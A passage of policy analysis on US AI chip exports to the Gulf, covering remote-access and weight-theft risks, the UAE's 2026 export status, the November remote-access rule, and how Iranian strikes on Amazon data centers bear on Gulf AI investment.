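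In return, Soliman accepts conditions on end users, on-site staff and the location of equipment, and wants investors to identify their core and secondary technology partners. He doesn't say how strict the conditions should be. Surprisingly, he attaches them to the faster CFIUS track for Gulf investment in the United States, not to exports of American chips. The December report mainly warns against delaying those exports.

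The January memo goes further, calling for published security requirements and fixed delivery times. The requirements would cover site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. The conditions from the CFIUS proposal would fit among them. Officials could check the chips' location to detect smuggling, screen cloud customers for Chinese companies, and vet the staff who can access sensitive files.

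### Diversion, remote access and weight theft

Critics worry that China could benefit from American technology in the Gulf in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

Diversion means shipping the chips on to China or selling them to a company that does. In November 2026, BIS singled out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as posing an unacceptable risk of diversion. The UAE is not on that list, which modestly supports Soliman's case. Saudi Arabia isn't either, but that is weaker evidence because exporters already needed licenses to sell there. Large data centers also make smuggling harder to hide, because inspectors can count the chips in a known building if they are allowed in.

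A Chinese company can use chips in Abu Dhabi without smuggling them, by renting them over the internet. For years, American export controls did not forbid this. BIS concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover selling computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It could still restrict the practice through the terms of individual licenses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such gaps for years.

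Weight theft means copying the files that hold a trained model, which lets the thief run the model without paying to train it. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND told the news site Transformer that American companies should expect their weights to be "significantly harder" to secure if they build abroad. The risk applies to running models as well as training them, because a company that answers users from Abu Dhabi must normally keep a copy of the model there. Soliman's plan for the Gulf to serve Asia and Africa would therefore put American labs' most valuable files in the region. Counting chips would not reveal that someone had copied a file, and no one could reliably get the copy back.

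Much of the concern is about G42. In The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (November 2026), the Gulf specialist Elizabeth Dent writes that the company publicly renounced its Chinese links after the Biden administration declared it a security risk. She wants independent checks on its ownership, operations and partners because diplomatic assurances aren't enough. Dent also warns that China could gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected software without the Gulf operator knowing. She sees a similar problem in Saudi Arabia, which continues to work with both American and Chinese technology companies.

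Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, mentions reported ties between G42 and Huawei, as well as American intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. These concerns show why officials wanted conditions on the sales, but they do not show that G42 has passed American technology to China.

Soliman answers these worries only in general terms. He argues in the primer that the United States can supply the chips and secure the firmware and cloud software they run on, and he writes of "coordinated safeguards". American control of the cloud software would help limit who can rent the chips, but his recommendations don't separately address remote access or stolen weights. In the January memo he calls Saudi Arabia and the UAE "trusted hubs" and cites the export approvals as a sign of that trust.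 The approvals show that Washington was willing to sell, but they aren't the independent verification that Dent wants.

### The UAE's new status in July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department announced it was moving the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, alongside longstanding NATO allies. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the UAE government and approved companies could now get advanced chips without a license. The approved companies include G42, Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. As reasons for the move, the department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's help in the war that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

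The change also ended the security conditions on earlier shipments, because the department had imposed them through the licenses. Those conditions included limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE. According to the Just Security article, G42 and other state-backed companies can now buy millions of chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier talks. The article also says that the American government now has less visibility into how operators in the Gulf protect model weights, and less legal authority over it.

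They think Washington got little in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials did reportedly promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight if it happens. The UAE had also made substantial promises earlier. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* describes a commitment to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those the UAE builds at home, along with guarantees against technology leaks. But Washington secured those promises while it still controlled each sale, so it's fair to ask what it received for the new concession of giving up that control.

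The authors also raise a possible conflict of interest. They report that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. The November 2025 chip approvals came after the purchase. The authors suggest that the family's financial ties to G42's royal owner "may also have helped" the UAE win its new status. The order of events doesn't prove this allegation about motive.

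### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Four months later, Washington restored some of the control it had given up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, amid a scandal over the alleged rerouting of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI, the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on chip shipments.

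An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. An operator that takes on such customers after the chips arrive also needs a license. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people.

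Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across a single data center or several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much eight-bit arithmetic, which lowers the limit to roughly 300 chips. At Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that is 0.06 percent of the chips at a one-gigawatt site. A large Gulf operator could therefore do very little business with Chinese AI companies before it needed a license.

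The rule is easier to evade than its low threshold suggests. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without crossing the threshold at any of them. It could also try to conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere, so BIS requires data centers and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

The rule doesn't exempt the UAE or Saudi Arabia from the remote-access limit, which covers data centers "wherever located". The rules for ordinary chip purchases now differ between the two countries. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule restores the earlier license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia was in D:4 when BIS adopted that requirement in 2023, so exporters should still need licenses to sell there. The UAE left D:4 in July. Neither country is among the five that BIS added because of diversion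 risk.

The UAE could still lose its new status. BIS warns that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, or restrict imports from them. Washington keeps some leverage over Abu Dhabi, but to use it, Washington must discover a violation and be willing to punish an ally. Dent calls the Gulf a test of whether Washington can enforce the new approach.

The rule adds no protection against weight theft. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, so little is lost in practice, but nothing in the November measures replaces it.

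### How the changes compare with his advice

The UAE received freer access to chips than Soliman had asked for, with fewer safeguards. He had wanted public requirements that held every trusted partner to the same standard, but in July the Commerce Department dropped both the licenses and its requirements for the UAE. It also promoted only one of the six states he wanted to designate. HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia, still has to go through the approval process that he criticized for its delays, and the Just Security article predicts that both Saudi Arabia and Israel will seek the UAE's terms.

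The November rule is closer to Soliman's advice in that it sets a public limit that investors can read before they build. But that limit applies only to remote access, and the threat of a downgrade brings back some of the uncertainty he wanted to remove.

Washington has not signed the compact with all six GCC states that Soliman proposed. The nearest equivalent is Pax Silica, a US-led group founded in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, including chips, minerals and energy. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the UAE, Qatar and Israel signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026. The declaration sets out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and proposes five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chains. It is much looser than Soliman's compact, and Al-Monitor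 does not name Saudi Arabia among the Middle Eastern signatories.

Soliman does not appear to have commented publicly on either the July or the November rule. His essay *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026) came out two days after the Federal Register published the UAE's new status, but it is about the war.

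## Whether the case survives attacks on Gulf data centers

That essay was his second on the war, which began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces, and hit a data center within a day.

### The strikes on Amazon

On March 1, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said that "objects" had struck one of its data centers in the UAE and caused a fire, according to Daily Sabah's *AWS flags power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid strikes*. Later accounts often give the date only as "early March", and they differ on which sites Iran hit. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles struck three, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS's more exact statement, which appears in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes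 Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), was that drones "directly struck" two sites in the UAE, while a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. Soliman's July essay follows AWS's version.

About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and the outages spread to banking, payments and delivery apps. Cloud companies guard against outages by dividing each region into "availability zones", clusters of data centers that are supposed to fail independently. This protects against a fire in one building, but an enemy can choose several targets, and two of the three UAE zones lost power at the same time.

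Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. American forces run some of their work on AWS, though Kahn wrote in March that it was not publicly known whether the strikes had affected that work.

AWS's Bahrain operation suffered most. AWS confirmed another disruption there on March 24, according to Channels TV's *Amazon’s Cloud Arm Says Bahrain Service Disrupted After Drone Attacks* (2026), and another strike damaged the operation in early April. A ceasefire in June collapsed within weeks, and in July Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centers again, Just Security reports. On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or recover data held only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers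 had already used backups to move elsewhere. AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has not said when service will return.

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed the site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. Construction has continued, and a press release carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) on November 17 still gave 2026 as the date for the first stage.

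The war has not ended either. On December 5, ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran were still trading strikes, though less often, while Qatar's prime minister said mediation sometimes reached a stalemate.

### What the war has left unchanged

In his May 2026 essay, Soliman argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors doubt the Gulf's stability. He writes that the region's capital, energy and location are the same as before the war, and that Gulf officials have told him they will not slow down. In his July essay in Foreign Policy, he disputes the idea that "there is no playbook" for building AI infrastructure in contested territory. He thinks Ukraine has one. In its summary of the essay, Foreign Policy (2026) says the Gulf should copy Kyiv's response to Russian threats.

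Soliman's case is strongest on energy. Closing the Strait of Hormuz stops tankers, but a power station in Abu Dhabi can keep burning local fuel. He concedes that Iranian attacks on the power stations themselves would bring "a different order of risk", because they could end cheap electricity for some time. That had not happened when he wrote in May, but he did not dismiss it as theoretical.

The money is less secure than he suggests. Soliman admits that the war has tightened Gulf budgets, and *The Iran War Is Pushing the Gulf Beyond Washington* (2026) reports that Qatar's economy contracted by 7 percent. Funds with trillions in savings can get through a bad year, but governments now also need money for repairs and air defense. The funds may also prefer to build elsewhere, even if they can afford to keep building in the Gulf.

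The Gulf's closeness to Mumbai makes data travel quickly only if the cables work, and the region's submarine cables run through the Strait of Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandab, at the mouth of the Red Sea. Iran has threatened to cut them. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs said in Responsible Statecraft's *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve for a new round* (2026) that attacking cables and data centers together would do more harm than attacking them separately. A company that loses a data center normally moves its work abroad, and it needs the cables to do so. Schneider expected a combined attack to degrade service for weeks or months, though probably not to cause a full blackout.

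### Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan

Soliman argues that threatened states tend to invest more in a strategic industry, and gives three examples. Ukraine expanded its defense technology industry under Russian bombardment, and Western defense companies increased their presence there. In South Korea, President Park Chung-hee began a state-led industrial drive after Richard Nixon signaled in 1969 that some American troops would leave. Taiwan built the world's most important chip industry during five decades of Chinese threats.

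These cases show that a government can stay committed to an industry despite danger. They are weaker evidence about the Gulf, where the government is only one of the parties that must stay. South Korea and Taiwan built their own companies, staffed mostly by their own citizens. The Gulf projects need Nvidia's chips, American cloud operators and imported engineers, all of which could go elsewhere. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, against more than 90 percent in Israel. The figure for Saudi Arabia is over 50 percent, so the comparison fits Saudi Arabia better than the UAE.

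Gulf data centers could also lose customers more easily than Ukraine's arms makers or Taiwan's chipmakers. Ukraine's arms makers sell to an army that needs their products because of the war. Taiwan's customers have had few other places to buy the most advanced chips, and China has threatened Taiwan's chip factories but not bombed them. But a bank in Mumbai that rents computing power from Abu Dhabi can rent it from an Indian data center instead.

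Ukraine also responded in 2022 by moving government data to cloud data centers abroad, an awkward precedent for a country that wants to host other people's data. Gulf governments could not easily do the same in March, because their own laws required sensitive public data to stay within their borders. An earlier article in Responsible Statecraft says they discovered this legal barrier when cloud companies advised clients to move.

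American support helps deter attacks on Taiwan and South Korea, but it may have helped attract them to the Gulf. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including sites belonging to AWS, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also reports that Gulf advisers are asking whether alignment with Washington made their countries safer or "paint[ed] a target" on them. Responsible Statecraft notes that Iran did not attack Chinese data centers in the region. Chinese equipment might not have kept anyone safe, since Iran had military reasons to strike countries with American bases, but the pattern of attacks still gives Gulf governments a reason to hedge, which Soliman has to overcome in arguing for an American stack.

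### How to defend a data center

Soliman wants the Gulf states to plan the defense of data centers alongside their construction. He recommends spreading capacity over several sites, so that no single cluster is worth a large attack, and giving each site enough spare power and cooling to keep running after partial damage. He also wants hardened buildings and a defense arrangement, either with Washington or among the Gulf states, that gives data centers the same priority as oil and gas facilities.

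He sees two options for air defense, which governments could combine. They could put missiles, guns and perhaps lasers around each large site, or rely on the national systems that already protect cities and bases. He thinks the national approach could cost more, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few sites, and that it could fail if the system lets too much through. But Gulf governments must defend their cities anyway, so the extra cost of covering a data center near one may be modest. Interceptors are scarce, however, and a battery that guards a data center can't also guard a distant airport.

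The UAE appears to be moving in the direction he recommends. Reuters' sources said in September that the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, though the first phase would stay where it is. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and electronic jamming, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was going as planned.

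Dispersing data centers costs more because each additional site needs its own guards, generators and cables. Scattered sites also suit inference better than training, since a company that trains a large model wants its chips close together. Atalan, in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, suggests that Gulf states hold backup capacity for one another, which would spread the cost. But a backup in Qatar is within reach of the same Iranian missiles, and Atalan also recommends capacity in places such as India, Singapore and the United States. Customers who keep more of their work outside the Gulf have less reason to pay for a site there.

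### What the interception figures mean

Soliman supports his optimism with figures on Iranian attacks through May 6:

| Weapon | Launched | Impacts | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 6.8% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 4.9% |
| Total | 7,409 | 403 | 5.4% |

He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present", but expects the advantage to shift between attackers and defenders as both sides improve their weapons.

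The rate is impressive for a country trying to limit casualties, but it is a much weaker guide to whether one building will stay open. Suppose that each drone aimed at a site has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of *n* drones gets through is then 1 − 0.951ⁿ, which is 39 percent for 10 drones, 63 percent for 20, and 92 percent for 50. To keep the risk from a 20-drone attack to 10 percent, the defenders would need about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each drone.

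This is a simplification. A drone that gets through may still miss, and a campus with its own air defenses should do better than the regional average. But a large enough attack can exhaust the defenders' interceptors, making later drones more likely to get through than the first.

A few hits can disable a data center because much of the equipment that keeps it running sits outside the server halls. Winter-Levy pointed out that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Generators are also exposed. In March, AWS reported water damage from putting out fires, and the Bahrain site lost service even though the drone had only landed nearby. A handful of the 403 impacts caused all of this.

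Soliman could fairly reply that most of the region's data centers were unharmed. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) cites the research firm DC Byte, which counted 233 data centers in the Gulf and found in March that the conflict had affected only a few. But Iran chooses its targets deliberately, and a giant American-backed campus beside an air base is far more likely to be attacked than the average data center in that count.

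### Costs and investors

Even a site that Iran never hits becomes more expensive to build. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in June that blockades of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed hardware deliveries. The Just Security article estimates how such problems would affect investors' returns, using a model of data center economics that two of its authors had published. It assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs (excluding computer equipment), and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital costs a year. Under those assumptions, which the article calls relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

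A six-month delay alone removes the Gulf's main advantage, which is speed. By one estimate, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, against 24 in the United States. Another six months would make the UAE four months slower. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay would cost an American site of that size more than $500 million over its lifetime, so half a year might cost around $250 million.

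Insurance would also offset much of the savings on electricity. At Soliman's figure of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, a premium of 0.5 percent would be $150 million to $250 million a year, which is more than half, and perhaps nearly all, of the roughly $260 million saved.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared the full cost of a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the US and found similar totals, so modest war costs can reverse the model's ranking. GovAI also warned that its estimates were provisional, since nobody had yet built a data center that large in the UAE. A lower return than in Texas can still be a profit, and a company that can't get electricity in Texas might accept it.

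Soliman's best answer is that Gulf governments don't invest like ordinary companies. They have long horizons, and they often put up the capital for their American partners. If Abu Dhabi pays for a site and a missile destroys it, the American partner loses customers and time but not the $30 billion. So it's plausible that construction will continue at returns a private investor would refuse. But the risk remains, and Washington still loses the computing power if the chips are destroyed, whoever paid for them.

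He also points out that Brookfield Asset Management kept its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's state fund, which is evidence that not all large investors have left. But Brookfield is only one investor, it has a state partner, and CSIS says Iran attacked Qatar less fiercely than the most closely aligned Gulf states. Customers have been more cautious. Atalan reports that Indian data centers received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, and a private equity manager told Semafor that interest in European sites was stronger than expected. Gulf investors are also diversifying. MGX, for example, recently put more money into a data center near Paris.

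Soliman acknowledges that the hyperscalers, the American companies that run the largest clouds, answer to shareholders who have little patience for damaged buildings and long outages. He wrote in May that some of the companies were waiting, though industry contacts had told him that projects could speed up quickly once the outlook was clearer. He thought much would depend on when the war ended and whether Washington and Tehran could reach a lasting agreement. The June deal soon collapsed, and in early December President Trump ruled out another, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).
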